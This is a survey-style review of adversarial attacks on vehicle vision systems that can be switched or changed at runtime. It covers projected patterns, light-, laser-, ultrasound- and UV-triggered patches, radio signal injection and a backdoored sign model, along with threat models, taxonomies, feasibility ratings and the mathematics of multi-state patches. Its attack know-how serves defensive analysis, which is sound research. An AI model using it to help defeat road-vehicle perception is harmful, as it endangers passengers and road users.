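# Adversarial attacks on vision systems that can be switched or changed while they run: threat models and defences

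## How cameras and vision models are attacked, and what runtime control means

Computer vision software identifies what is in a camera's images, such as a stop sign, a pedestrian or the edge of a lane. Cars, drones and security systems act on its output. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the software's input to make the output wrong. Most attacks in the physical world use a printed pattern, which affects every camera that passes for as long as the pattern stays up. In a runtime-controlled attack, the attacker can switch the effect on and off, or alter it, after putting the attack in place. Such attacks can use projected light, screens, lasers, sound, electromagnetic interference or patterns that stay harmless until something activates them.

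### Models, patches and what the attacker knows

The target is usually a neural network trained on labelled images. An image classifier takes a picture, often a close crop of one object, and outputs a probability for each of its classes. An object detector takes an image of the whole scene and outputs boxes, each with a label and usually a confidence score. Some driving systems do both jobs in one network. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) describes others that first run a detector to find anything sign-like and then a classifier to name it. To make a two-stage system mistake one sign for another, the attacker has to fool the classifier while still letting the detector find the sign.

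An adversarial example is an input that resembles an ordinary one but changes the model's prediction. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), two research groups independently found an effective way to make them in 2013. The method computes how the output responds to each part of the input, then adjusts the input in the direction that makes the answer worse. Early attacks of this kind edited pixels in a stored image. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, distinguish digital attacks, which change pixels after the camera has recorded them, from physical attacks, which change the object or the imaging process beforehand. Faint pixel changes rarely survive a lens and a change of distance, so physical attackers tend to use an adversarial patch, a strong, visible pattern confined to a small area, which they can print and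 which works across many scenes.

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into three types by their aim. Hiding attacks make a real object go undetected, creating attacks make a nonexistent object appear, and altering attacks make a classifier mistake one object for another. An altering attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do. It is targeted, and harder to carry out, if the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign.

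How hard these attacks are depends on what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls somewhere in between. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model and develop an attack on that. The attack often works on the real model too, which is called transferability.

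### The printed stop sign

The standard reference for fixed attacks is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would label it "Speed Limit 45". They wrote the altered image as x′ = x + δ, where x is the clean image and δ the perturbation, and looked for a δ satisfying f(x + δ) = y\*, where f is the classifier and y\* the label they wanted.

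A δ that works in only one photograph is of little use on a road, so the team searched for a single δ that brought the classifier's output as close as possible, on average, to the label y\* across many views of the sign. Some views were real photographs taken from different distances and angles, and others were synthetic variations. A mask confined the changes to sticker-shaped areas of the sign, and a penalty term discouraged colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

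The stickers produced the target label in all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the stationary test. In the drive-by test, filmed with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph, they did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The classifier was small and distinguished only 17 kinds of sign. It had no detector to find the sign, so the researchers cropped each image by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the target label about 70% of the time. The experiment showed that one unchanging object can fool a classifier from many viewpoints, but not that it can fool a car's whole vision system.

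Those percentages are attack success rates, which different experiments define differently. Eykholt and colleagues divided the number of attacked images that received the target label by the number of clean images, taken from the same distances and angles, that the model classified correctly. This keeps the model's ordinary mistakes out of the score, but not the effect of covering part of the object. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) address this in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* by scoring a patch only on images where the model still finds the person when a plain grey square replaces the patch.

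On that stricter count, fixed patches still work against current models, but with very uneven success. Liang and colleagues trained a separate patch against each of eleven models to hide a person. The patch succeeded on 78.3% of eligible images for the detector YOLO11s and 65.3% for the newer YOLO26s. For vision-language models, which locate objects in response to a written prompt, success rates ranged from 9.2% to 57.7%. Several of those models rarely or never omitted the box and instead put it in the wrong place, which may be harder for the rest of a system to detect. The team had white-box access and added the patches digitally, so the figures don't account for any effectiveness lost when patches are printed and captured by a real camera.

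### From the lens to the model

A printed patch changes the scene in front of the camera and leaves the camera itself alone. For the attacks that follow, it is useful to treat the camera as a chain of components, most of which someone outside the car can disturb. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 security papers on this chain in autonomous vehicles.

Light first passes through the lens. An outsider who can touch the lens can put a translucent sticker on it, or scratch it or its protective cover in a way that looks like ordinary wear, as in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026). Without touching the camera, an attacker can aim light into the lens so that internal reflections produce flare. Many consumer cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light, which silicon sensors detect but people cannot see. Zimmer and colleagues report that car makers often leave this filter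 out because it adds cost and makes the camera worse at seeing in low light and finding lane markings. The cameras on those cars can therefore pick up an invisible infrared pattern on a sign.

A mosaic of tiny colour filters sits behind the lens because the light-sensitive elements cannot tell colours apart. The common layout has one red, one blue and two green filters in each block of four, and car cameras often replace some of these with clear ones. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues found no attack or defence aimed at the filters, but the regular grid of light-sensitive elements beneath them can interact with fine stripes in the scene and produce false patterns.

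Exposure is the time during which a sensor element collects light. A strong beam can saturate the element and blind the camera. Exposure also determines how much of a changing light source's output appears in one frame. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes a spinning infrared display that draws a shape as it turns. The camera records the whole shape only if the exposure lasts at least one full rotation, so with typical cameras the attack works only at dawn or night. Software usually adjusts exposure based on recent images, so a sudden change in the scene can also alter the settings for later frames.

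Most sensors use a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads out the image one row at a time (*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, 2026), so rows in the same frame capture slightly different moments. A lamp or laser that flickers faster than the frame rate brightens some rows and leaves others dark, producing stripes that a person at the scene would not see. The signal is electrical during readout, so electromagnetic interference can corrupt it directly. Signal injection means corrupting the image through the camera's hardware in this way, without changing the scene.

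Attackers can also exploit image stabilisation, in which motion sensors measure shake and the camera compensates for it. Sound at the right pitch can make the sensors register movement that is not happening, and the compensation then blurs a picture that would have been sharp.

An image signal processor next rebuilds full colour from the mosaic, removes noise, and often rescales or compresses the result. Rescaling discards pixels, so an attacker can prepare an image whose hidden content appears only at the smaller size. Two of the four attacks that Kühr, Hamad and colleagues place at this stage assume that the attacker has already broken into the software, so they are less of a threat from the roadside. The model comes last and works on the output of the earlier steps, so an outsider normally influences it only through them.

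### Threat models

A threat model defines what a defender is meant to defend against by specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and the constraints under which the attack has to work. In *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021), for example, the attacker wants particular cars to miss a stop sign. The attacker may know the detector fully or may rely on an attack transferring from another model, and can point a projector at the sign from anywhere with a line of sight, without touching it. The main constraint is daylight, which washes the projection out.

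Leaving out one of the four parts can make a result look far more general than it is. For example, a success rate measured in a dark car park against a known model does not show how well the attack works in daylight or against an unknown model.

### Adding time

Eykholt and colleagues' δ has no time in it, because a sticker does not change. Runtime control amounts to replacing δ with δ(t), a perturbation that depends on the moment. The frame a camera records at time t is then roughly

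x(t) + Tₜ(δ(t)),

where x(t) is the clean frame and Tₜ stands for everything that distance, angle, lighting and the camera do to the perturbation on its way into the image. δ(t) includes all that the attacker contributes, so for a printed pattern with a separate trigger it means the two together. (Where the trigger is blur, the plus sign is shorthand for "combined with".)

Suppose three vehicles approach a stop sign in turn: a road authority's survey car, a taxi that is the attacker's target, and a bus.

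With a fixed attack, δ(t) = δ₀ at all times. The sign looks larger to the taxi as it gets closer, but this is a change in Tₜ that the attacker plays no part in. All three vehicles meet the same pattern, and the survey car may well report it. An older objection to this scenario, raised in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), is that an attacker can deface a sign as visibly as they like, and that self-driving cars have to cope with missing stop signs anyway, since signs blow over. Lovisotto and colleagues concede that a sticker patch that always hides the sign is equivalent to removing it. Runtime control answers part of the objection, because nobody can remove a sign for one taxi and have it back for the bus. But a car that handles missing signs safely still has some protection against a hiding attack, however well timed.

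A switchable attack has a few states, all prepared beforehand, so δ(t) is always one of δ₀, δ₁, …, δₖ. δ₀ is now the dormant state, in which the model's output stays correct. The attacker leaves the pattern dormant for the survey car, activates it for the taxi, and lets it go dormant again before the bus arrives. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states the requirement as two conditions, f(x′) = y₁ and f(x′ ⊕ (c, P)) = y₂, with y₁ and y₂ different. Here x′ is the object with its printed patch, which never changes, and c is a trigger, such as coloured light or a traffic cone, at position P. In the paper's example, a green light makes the detector miss the stop sign, while a cone beside the sign makes the detector label it "No Passing".

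A switchable attack needs at least two figures, one for how often it succeeds when active and one for how often it takes effect when it should be dormant. For example, if the bus hits a pothole and its camera shakes, a pattern built to respond to blur could take effect without a signal from the attacker. The success rate for the active state doesn't measure how often these false activations happen.

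In a reconfigurable attack, δ(t) can be any pattern the device can show, and the attacker can load a new one during operation. A projector or screen could hide the sign from the taxi and then, ten seconds later, show the bus a pattern made for a different manufacturer's model. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they compare earlier attacks, marking each as "triggered", "dynamic", both or neither. The stop-sign stickers are neither, while several laser and infrared attacks are only triggered, which makes them switchable. The projector attack by Lovisotto and colleagues is both triggered and dynamic.

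Their comparison has no column for whether the attacker is watching. In a feedback-driven attack, δ(t) = g(o(t − τ)), where o is what the attacker observes, τ is the delay before the attack responds, and g is the rule that sets δ based on that observation. At the stop sign, the device would track the taxi and change the pattern as the viewing angle changed. An attack of this kind uses observations to choose each pattern, which can come from a short prepared list or be made on the spot.

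In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues attached flat screens to a car and switched between patches prepared for different viewing angles as the camera moved. This kept the detector YOLOv2 from detecting the car in up to 90% of video frames. But they switched the patches by hand and did not build the part that would locate the camera. The result suggests that matching the patch to the viewing angle helps, but they did not test whether an automatic system could do this quickly and accurately enough.

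The attacker is also limited by what they can observe. Zimmer and colleagues consider it infeasible to obtain an approaching car's camera images in real time. If they are right, o at the roadside consists of things like the taxi's position and speed, and the attacker has to guess the output of the taxi's model. The camera also adds delay. Lovisotto and colleagues found that recorded colours took a few frames to settle after a projection appeared.

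### Triggers and backdoors

The word "trigger" is also used for backdoors, a different kind of attack. A backdoor attacker interferes with training so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain mark appears but otherwise behaves normally. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data the model processes in use.

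The two can look identical to someone on the street. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paints a heart on a traffic sign in fluorescent ink, which is invisible until someone shines ultraviolet light on it. The mark has a dormant state, an active state and a remote switch, so in terms of δ(t) it is a switchable attack. But the attacker also has full control of the model's training, mixes falsely labelled images of marked signs in with the clean images, and uploads the resulting model to a public platform for others to download. The heart works because the model was trained on those false labels, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained without them to misread a sign with a heart on it.

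The patterns of Zhu and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues work on models that nobody has tampered with. Their designers had the harder task of finding a shape that exploits a model's existing weaknesses only when the trigger is present. A company that trains its own model on data it trusts largely blocks the route that FIGhost depends on, but remains just as exposed to a triggered patch.

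## What the attacker must have: a comparison of published threat models

How serious a runtime-controlled attack is depends on what the attacker must own, know and do. Researchers describe these requirements in the threat-model sections of their papers, and the requirements differ greatly even between attacks with nearly the same goal.

### Seven attacks side by side

Lovisotto and colleagues project a pattern onto a stop sign. Zhu and colleagues use a printed patch that takes effect when ultrasound disturbs the camera's image stabilisation and blurs the picture. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *L-HAWK*, replace the ultrasound with a laser, which adds coloured stripes to the picture. Jiang and colleagues designed a patch that responds to coloured light or a nearby object. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ITPATCH*, paint a sign with fluorescent ink and light it with an ultraviolet lamp, as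 in FIGhost, but don't tamper with the model's training. Kühr and colleagues mount a spinning infrared display on the sign. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* deals with an attacker who uses radio waves to corrupt the data on its way from the image sensor to the processor.

| Attack | Access beforehand | Presence during the attack | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the camera | Aim and timing | Main limits |
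|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector: Lovisotto and colleagues | None, only a line of sight to the sign | Projector near the sign | Full, or transfer from another model | None stated | Fixed sign; on while the target approaches | Daylight |
| Patch and ultrasound: Zhu and colleagues | Placing the patch | Emitter on the target car, in a following car or at the roadside | A similar model, or transfer | Same camera model, including its motion sensors | Sound must reach the sensors while the patch is in view | Short range |
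| Patch and laser: Liu and colleagues | Placing the patch | Laser with a line of sight to the lens | Type and architecture, or transfer | Same camera model | Moving lens; pulses must suit the camera's row-by-row exposure | Angle, distance, ambient light, vehicle speed |
| Patch and visible trigger: Jiang and colleagues | Placing the patch | Someone or something to light the patch or place the object | Full, or none | None | Fixed sign; trigger changed between vehicles | Harder to design with each added effect |
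| Fluorescent ink: Yuan and colleagues | Painting the sign | Remote-controlled roadside lamp, or a lamp in a nearby car | Outputs only | None stated | Fixed sign; on for one vehicle or at chosen hours | Ambient light |
| Infrared display: Kühr and colleagues | Mounting the display on the sign | Nobody | No access to the model's internals | Whether it lacks an infrared filter | Nothing to aim after mounting | Dawn or night, for typical cameras |
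| Radio interference: *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* | None | Transmitter near the camera, no line of sight needed | None stated | Its data protocol | Antenna near the camera's wiring | Tested at 20 cm or less |

The biggest difference in the table is between triggers that act on the scene and triggers that act on the camera. A projector, a coloured light, an ultraviolet lamp and an infrared display all change how the sign looks. The attacker works on an object that stays still, and needs to know little or nothing about the camera, but every suitable camera with a view of the sign is affected. In the earlier example of the survey car, the taxi and the bus, this attacker can single out the taxi only by timing the trigger, and will also affect the bus if it is right behind the taxi.

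The ultrasound and the laser act on the camera itself, so the camera of a car in the next lane captures only the dormant patch. The attacker can therefore target just one of two vehicles that pass the same sign at the same moment. However, the attacker has to reach one component of a moving vehicle and know in advance how that component will react. Radio interference also acts on the camera, but it is less selective because it passes through obstacles and can disturb several devices at once.

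The table has no column for feedback because the attacker doesn't see the output of the victim's model during the attack in any of the seven threat models. A person or sensor still has to watch the traffic, though. Jiang and colleagues let the attacker decide when to switch by judging the situation on the road, and Yuan and colleagues have the lamp come on as the chosen vehicle approaches.

Some attacks need much more precise timing than others. An attacker with a projector has to time it to within a few seconds. A laser has to come on in the same window and also pulse in a way that suits the camera's rolling shutter. Zhu and colleagues had a similar difficulty with sound. It was not synchronised with the camera, so the blur could vary from frame to frame, and they had to design the trigger to tolerate this.

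The power an attacker needs depends on what the signal competes with. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, an ordinary office projector can light a square metre at about 2,000 lux. This is ample in an office, where the lighting is around 500 lux, but hardly visible outdoors on a sunny day, at around 18,000 lux. Radio interference also has an upper limit on power, because too strong a signal can destroy the circuit. The camera then stops working, which most systems should detect more easily than altered images.

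Some requirements appear only in the methods sections. Before designing their pattern, Lovisotto and colleagues projected test colours onto the target surface and filmed the result to learn which colours they could produce. So an attacker who needs only a line of sight during the attack must also have taken measurements beforehand, on the sign itself or a good copy. For the infrared display, Kühr and colleagues photographed the sign and ran classifiers on many simulated images to find the best position for it.

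### What "black-box" covers

Six of the seven papers include a black-box attacker, but they define the term differently. Lovisotto and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues use it for an attacker who relies on transfer from another model. Jiang and colleagues use it for an attacker with no knowledge of the victim's model. Yuan and colleagues give the attacker the model's outputs, and argue that this is realistic because someone who buys the same car gets only the outputs.

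Access to a model's outputs is very useful to an attacker who can query it often enough. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker can easily send that many to a cloud service that accepts uploaded images. Attacking a car could mean showing its camera a physical sign hundreds of times, unless the attacker finds a way to feed images in directly. A black-box result obtained by querying a classifier on a laptop is therefore weaker evidence about production cars than the term "black-box" suggests.

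The radio attacker knows nothing about the model but a great deal about the hardware. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* describes this attacker in two ways that don't quite fit together. In the background section, the attacks require no specialised knowledge, only equipment that anyone can buy, but in the adversary model, the attacker knows the camera's data protocol in detail and can generate any waveform. The first description is probably of someone who wants to add noise and coloured stripes, and the second of someone who wants to control what the image shows. Assuming a strong attacker makes sense because the paper proposes a defence, but the experiments used a simple wave, from at most 20 centimetres away, against a small hobbyist computer with a camera attached.

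### Where the papers disagree

Zhu and colleagues published the first patch with a trigger that acts on the camera, and most later teams justify their own attacks by criticising that one. Jiang and colleagues object that the attacker has to obtain the victim's camera model, buy costly signal equipment and place it close to the target. Liu and colleagues argue that the attacker would have to carry a 30-centimetre-wide ultrasound device to within seven metres of a speeding car. Yuan and colleagues add that background noise can interfere with the trigger.

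The criticism about range is fair, but besides carrying the device up to the car, the attacker in Zhu and colleagues' threat model can put the emitter in a following vehicle or attach it to the target car in advance. Attaching it solves the problems of range and aim, but the attacker must touch the car and leave a device on it, which an attacker with a projector never has to do.

The biggest difference between the threat models of Jiang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues is whether the attacker needs a camera that matches the target vehicle's. Liu and colleagues require one, and consider this feasible because the details of most vehicles' cameras are public. This seems right for a common car, since an attacker can buy the camera once and use the results against every car that has it. The requirement is much harder to meet if the attacker doesn't know in advance which vehicle will come,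 or if the maker changes suppliers.

Jiang and colleagues avoid the requirement by moving the trigger into the scene, using a traffic cone. The cone is cheap and inconspicuous, but someone has to put it out and take it away, and while it is there it triggers the attack on every vulnerable car that passes. Because cones are common on roads, a road crew could also activate the patch without knowing that it exists. Such accidental activation is less likely with a laser-triggered patch.

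The papers similarly disagree about infrared attacks. Yuan and colleagues dismiss them as easy to counter because most commercial cameras have filters that block infrared light. Zimmer and colleagues report that car makers often leave the filter out. Both claims can be true, since most commercial cameras are not in cars. Kühr and colleagues explicitly state that their attack requires a camera without the filter, so a defender can check a particular vehicle's camera specification to see whether it meets that condition.

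Researchers disagree about which attacks are controllable. In a comparison table, Yuan and colleagues do not mark the projector attack as "triggered", but Kühr and colleagues do. Kühr and colleagues are right, because a projector can be switched off, and Lovisotto and colleagues proposed the attack partly for that reason.

### Why an attacker would want control

The most common reason researchers give for making an attack switchable is to harm one vehicle and spare the rest. Lovisotto and colleagues expect that a sticker on a stop sign would make passengers suspicious when one car after another fails to stop. Zhu and colleagues are more concerned about pilot cars, test vehicles with up-to-date countermeasures that might find a fixed patch before the intended victim arrives. Liu and colleagues worry about unintended victims whose cars happen to have such countermeasures.

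Other reasons are convenience and timing. Yuan and colleagues describe an attacker who runs the lamp only between 4 p.m. and midnight, when poor visibility makes accidents more likely. The infrared display lets the attacker load new content for a different sign or model without returning to the site, and be elsewhere during the attack. Jiang and colleagues want one patch to serve several goals.

Another motive is to leave no trace. The attack by Lovisotto and colleagues fits this motive best, because the sign is unchanged once the projector is off. The other attacks on signs leave behind a patch, a coat of ink, or a display with a motor and a power supply. A dormant patch may not fool a pilot car's software, but a road inspector can still see and remove it. Switching an attack off also does not erase any footage that the target vehicle has stored, so investigators could still find the active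 pattern there.

All of these motives come from researchers reasoning about what an attacker might want. The real cases that NIST describes involve much simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about, and identified 100 as adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation.

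Those attackers wanted money from many victims and could easily try again when an attempt failed. Someone who wants to hurt a particular passenger has only a few chances and much more reason to avoid attention, so these cases are weak evidence about selective attacks on vehicles. They do suggest that attackers use elaborate methods only when simple ones don't work.

### What control costs

Yuan and colleagues sort attacks by price. Stickers and fluorescent ink cost less than $100, while the projector and ultrasound attacks cost more than $500. They price the projector alone at $1,500 to more than $44,000, presumably because brighter projectors cost more. Kühr and colleagues built their infrared display from inexpensive parts, but nobody sells one ready-made.

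Attacks also differ in whether the attacker must be present. Someone who puts up a sticker can be miles away when a car reaches it. A projector has to be running near the sign when the car arrives, and Yuan and colleagues point out that visible light can be traced to its source. They say the same of earlier laser attacks, although Liu and colleagues consider their own portable laser hard to notice. A remote-controlled lamp or display lets the attacker stay away, but leaves equipment at the scene that the police could find.

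Control also gives the attack more ways to fail. A sticker has to fool the model from wherever the car happens to be. With a triggered patch, the trigger also has to arrive in time and at the right strength, and the patch has to stay dormant until then. Liu and colleagues list five conditions that their attacker cannot control:

- the distance from the laser to the camera
- the angle at which the beam enters the lens
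- the camera's horizontal distance from the patch
- the ambient light
- the speed of the vehicle

Most of them change the brightness of the stripes and therefore the effect of the patch, so the team designed the patch to work across a range of values. Zhu and colleagues also had to keep their patch from responding to other kinds of blur, such as blur from strong vibration in normal driving. Jiang and colleagues show mathematically that each additional effect makes a working pattern harder to find.

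### How taxonomies and surveys classify these attacks

Official taxonomies put runtime-controlled attacks in the same category as stickers. NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The six capabilities are control of the training data, the model, the test data or the source code, a limit on control over labels, and the ability to query the model. Sticker and projector attacks are both classed as evasion attacks at the deployment stage by someone who controls the test data, meaning the input to the finished model. The only distinction the taxonomy makes about timing is between training and deployment. NIST's examples of physically realisable attacks are all fixed: printed glasses frames, stickers on road signs and ShapeShifter, an attack on object detectors.

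A team using this scheme as a checklist could test its system against printed patches and consider physical evasion covered. The checklist would not prompt the team to ask what a pattern does while dormant, or whether a test car would ever encounter the pattern while it is active.

The US non-profit MITRE maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. In the July 2026 version, an entry called "Physical Countermeasures" covers patterns on stickers or T-shirts, which disrupt the model, and laser pointers or light bulbs, which disrupt the sensor. The distinction between model and sensor is useful, but a projector doesn't fit it well because it uses light to mislead the model and leaves the sensor working normally. The entry belongs to a group about acquiring infrastructure, so it covers what the attacker obtains, not how the attacker operates it.

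A second entry, MITRE's *Physical Environment Access*, covers influencing a model by changing the place where its data comes from. It applies to all seven attacks and does not mention timing. The catalogue's "Command and Control" category covers communication with compromised systems inside the victim's network, but an attacker who switches on a lamp by remote control is communicating with their own equipment and does not need to compromise anything in that network.

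Surveys of the research literature mostly classify attacks by other properties too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 500 papers on robots, vehicles and other AI systems that act in the physical world. Its table of adversarial attacks on visual perception sorts 29 attacks, 14 of them physical, by whether they are white-box or black-box and digital or physical. The table includes only one of the seven attacks compared here, Lovisotto and colleagues' projector. It groups the projector with the stop-sign stickers as white-box and physical, although Lovisotto and colleagues also tested it on models they had no access to.

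*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to treating control over time as a category. Its section "Dynamic and Optical Attacks" covers the projector, an attack that uses a transparent display, and reflected light. It also includes infrared patches for thermal cameras, with no indication that anyone can switch them, so the section groups attacks partly by their use of light and partly by their ability to change. The survey also describes the projector as adjusting to moving targets in real time. Lovisotto and colleagues' attacker can change the projection at will, but their threat model includes no means of tracking a car.

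*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, narrows 1,041 records to 237 papers, of which 115 are about defences and 68 about attacks. It classifies threats by the stage of the AI life cycle, by the layer of the system affected, and by the weakness exploited and its consequences. Its time windows of exposure are the stages of data collection, training and use, which are much coarser than the seconds in which a vehicle passes a sign.

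Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, are stricter, including only work that follows an attack through to a failure of the whole vehicle. They started with 9,748 papers and kept 21. One of their research questions is whether published threat models are realistic, judged by what attackers know and how far they can manipulate the surroundings. The final number is small partly because of which publication venues the team selected, but also because much of the field's work doesn't follow attacks beyond the model's output.

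### Rating the effort

Car makers have a more practical tool in ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. It rates the feasibility of each possible attack as high, medium, low or very low, with high meaning that the attack takes little effort. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes one permitted method, which comes from an older standard for evaluating IT security and uses five factors: elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. Each factor receives a number, and the sum determines the rating, according to a manual by the software maker No Magic.

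According to itemis' *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by another software company, the standard rates how much effort an attack requires, not how probable it is, assuming that attackers choose the path of least effort.

The table below applies the five factors to three attacks on a stop sign. The ratings are only illustrative and do not come from the standard or any of the papers. They are in words because the inputs are too rough for numbers.

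| Factor | Printed sticker | Projector | Laser-triggered patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Short: design and print a pattern | Longer: also measure colours on the sign | Longest: design patch and laser signal together, then test on a matching camera |
| Specialist expertise | Machine learning | Machine learning, some optics | Machine learning, optics and camera electronics |
| Knowledge of the target | The model, or a similar one | The model, or a similar one | The model or a similar one, and the exact camera |
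| Window of opportunity | Any quiet minute at the sign | Dim light and a clear view while the target passes | A quiet minute to place the patch, then seconds with a clear line to a moving lens |
| Equipment | Standard | On general sale, but powerful | Specialised |
| Illustrative feasibility | High | Medium | Low |

Runtime control looks like a handicap on this scale because it leaves every factor the same or makes it worse for the attacker. It also lowers the chance of discovery, but the scale has no separate factor for that. At most, the chance of discovery could count under the window of opportunity, if a long stay at the sign raises the risk of being seen.

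The ratings also depend on how the analyst words the goal. The sticker is the easiest of the three if the goal is to make cars miss the stop sign, but it cannot make one chosen car miss the sign while the next car detects it. An analyst who leaves selectivity out of the scenario will therefore tend to rank runtime-controlled attacks below stickers and may not consider them again. Under the standard, analysts rate the impact of an attack separately, so harm to a particular passenger can count there, but only if someone has written down that scenario.

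The window of opportunity is hard to rate for attacks with two parts. Ansys' *Risk Graph*, documentation for a tool with a similar scale, defines it as the type of access an attacker needs combined with how long that access lasts. Placing a patch and firing a laser at a passing car differ in both. Rating them as separate steps is clearer, and the whole attack is at least as hard as its hardest step.

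Equipment ratings can overstate how hard an attack is. Ansys classes equipment as "bespoke", near the top of the scale, if it may need to be specially produced or is very expensive. The infrared display would count as bespoke because nobody sells one, yet Kühr and colleagues assume an attacker with only basic electrical engineering skills and cheap parts. The expertise and time an attack requires can also fall after it is rated. Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues have published their source code, which spares a later attacker much of the design work, but the attacker must still hit a moving lens.

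## What formal analysis shows about switching and timing

An attacker who controls an attack at runtime must also make one pattern behave differently under different conditions and decide when to activate it. Researchers have analysed both problems mathematically, using results from optimisation, game theory and optimal stopping theory.

### One pattern, several required outputs

A fixed attack has one requirement to meet, f(x + δ) = y\*. For a patch that responds to coloured light, Jiang and colleagues replace it with a list:

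f(x + δ) = y

f(x + δ + cₖ) = yₖ, for k = 1, …, N

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, c₁ to c_N are the triggers, yₖ is the output the attacker wants under trigger cₖ, and ε limits how much the pattern may change the sign. A computer searches for such a δ by minimising the sum of the losses for the dormant state and every active state. Each loss is a number that falls as the model's output approaches the one wanted in that state.

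The requirements conflict. A stop sign produces nearly the same image under green light as in daylight, so a change that makes the model misread one tends to make it misread the other. This helps a fixed attack such as that of Eykholt and colleagues, who wanted the same wrong label from every viewpoint. In a switchable attack, it tends to make the model misread the sign even when the attack should be dormant.

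A toy example shows how a switch can work. Suppose a detector reports a stop sign when its score is above 0. A clean sign scores 5, and a traffic cone beside it lowers the score by 2, so the detector still reports the sign. A patch that lowers the score by 4 also leaves the sign detected, with a score of 1. With both the patch and the cone, the score is −1 and the detector misses the sign. This design risks false activation, because the dormant sign has a margin of 1 instead of 5, which fog or dirt could erase.

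Each further goal narrows the choice of patterns. If S₀ is the set of patterns that leave the model correct without a trigger, and Sₖ the set that achieves goal k, a working pattern has to lie in all of them at once:

S = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ∩ S₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ … ∩ S_N

Jiang and colleagues prove that more goals make a pattern harder to find. Their proof is sound and rests entirely on the fact that adding a set to an intersection can never make the intersection larger. It doesn't establish how fast the intersection shrinks as goals are added, or when it becomes empty.

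*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how quickly an attack weakens as a model does more jobs on one image, such as labelling every pixel and estimating depth. It analyses how far a tiny perturbation can raise the average loss over M jobs. This depends on the gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects each loss. If the gradients are uncorrelated and similar in size, they partly cancel, and the attacker's effect shrinks as 1/√M, so it is half as large with four jobs as with one. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, the factor becomes √((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M).

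Treating each state of a switchable patch as a job is only an analogy. The theorem covers tiny changes and an average loss, while a patch is a large change and must succeed in each state separately. The analogy still helps explain the difficulty, because the dormant and active states require opposite changes to nearly the same image, which probably makes ρ negative. At ρ = −0.8, an attacker with two states can achieve about 32% of the effect available for one. A trigger that changes the image more should reduce the conflict, but people are also more likely to notice it.

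Measured success falls steeply as a patch is given more goals. On 100 road images, Jiang and colleagues counted a patch as successful only if it met the dormant requirement and every active one. With seven active goals the average success rate was 4.7%, and with eight the attack failed. Under this strict criterion, a success rate of about 68% for each of the eight states (seven active, one dormant) would produce the 4.7% figure if the states succeeded independently. On the same assumptions, an attacker who needs only the dormant state and one active state on a given day would get both about 46% of the time.

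A perturbation can have more states when it covers the whole picture and the attacker adds it digitally. In *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2024) made perturbations whose effect depends on a later operation, such as resizing, blurring, brightening or compressing the image. When they assigned a different false label to each of three ranges of image size and scored each range separately, average success ran from 66% to 99.9%, depending on the classifier. Success fell as they increased the number of conditions towards 25, at a rate that depended on the model and the operation. Resizing and compression allowed more labels than blurring and brightness changes, but were also more sensitive to small changes in the setting. An attacker may therefore have to choose between having many states and having states that tolerate an imprecise trigger.

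### Do the feasibility proofs hold?

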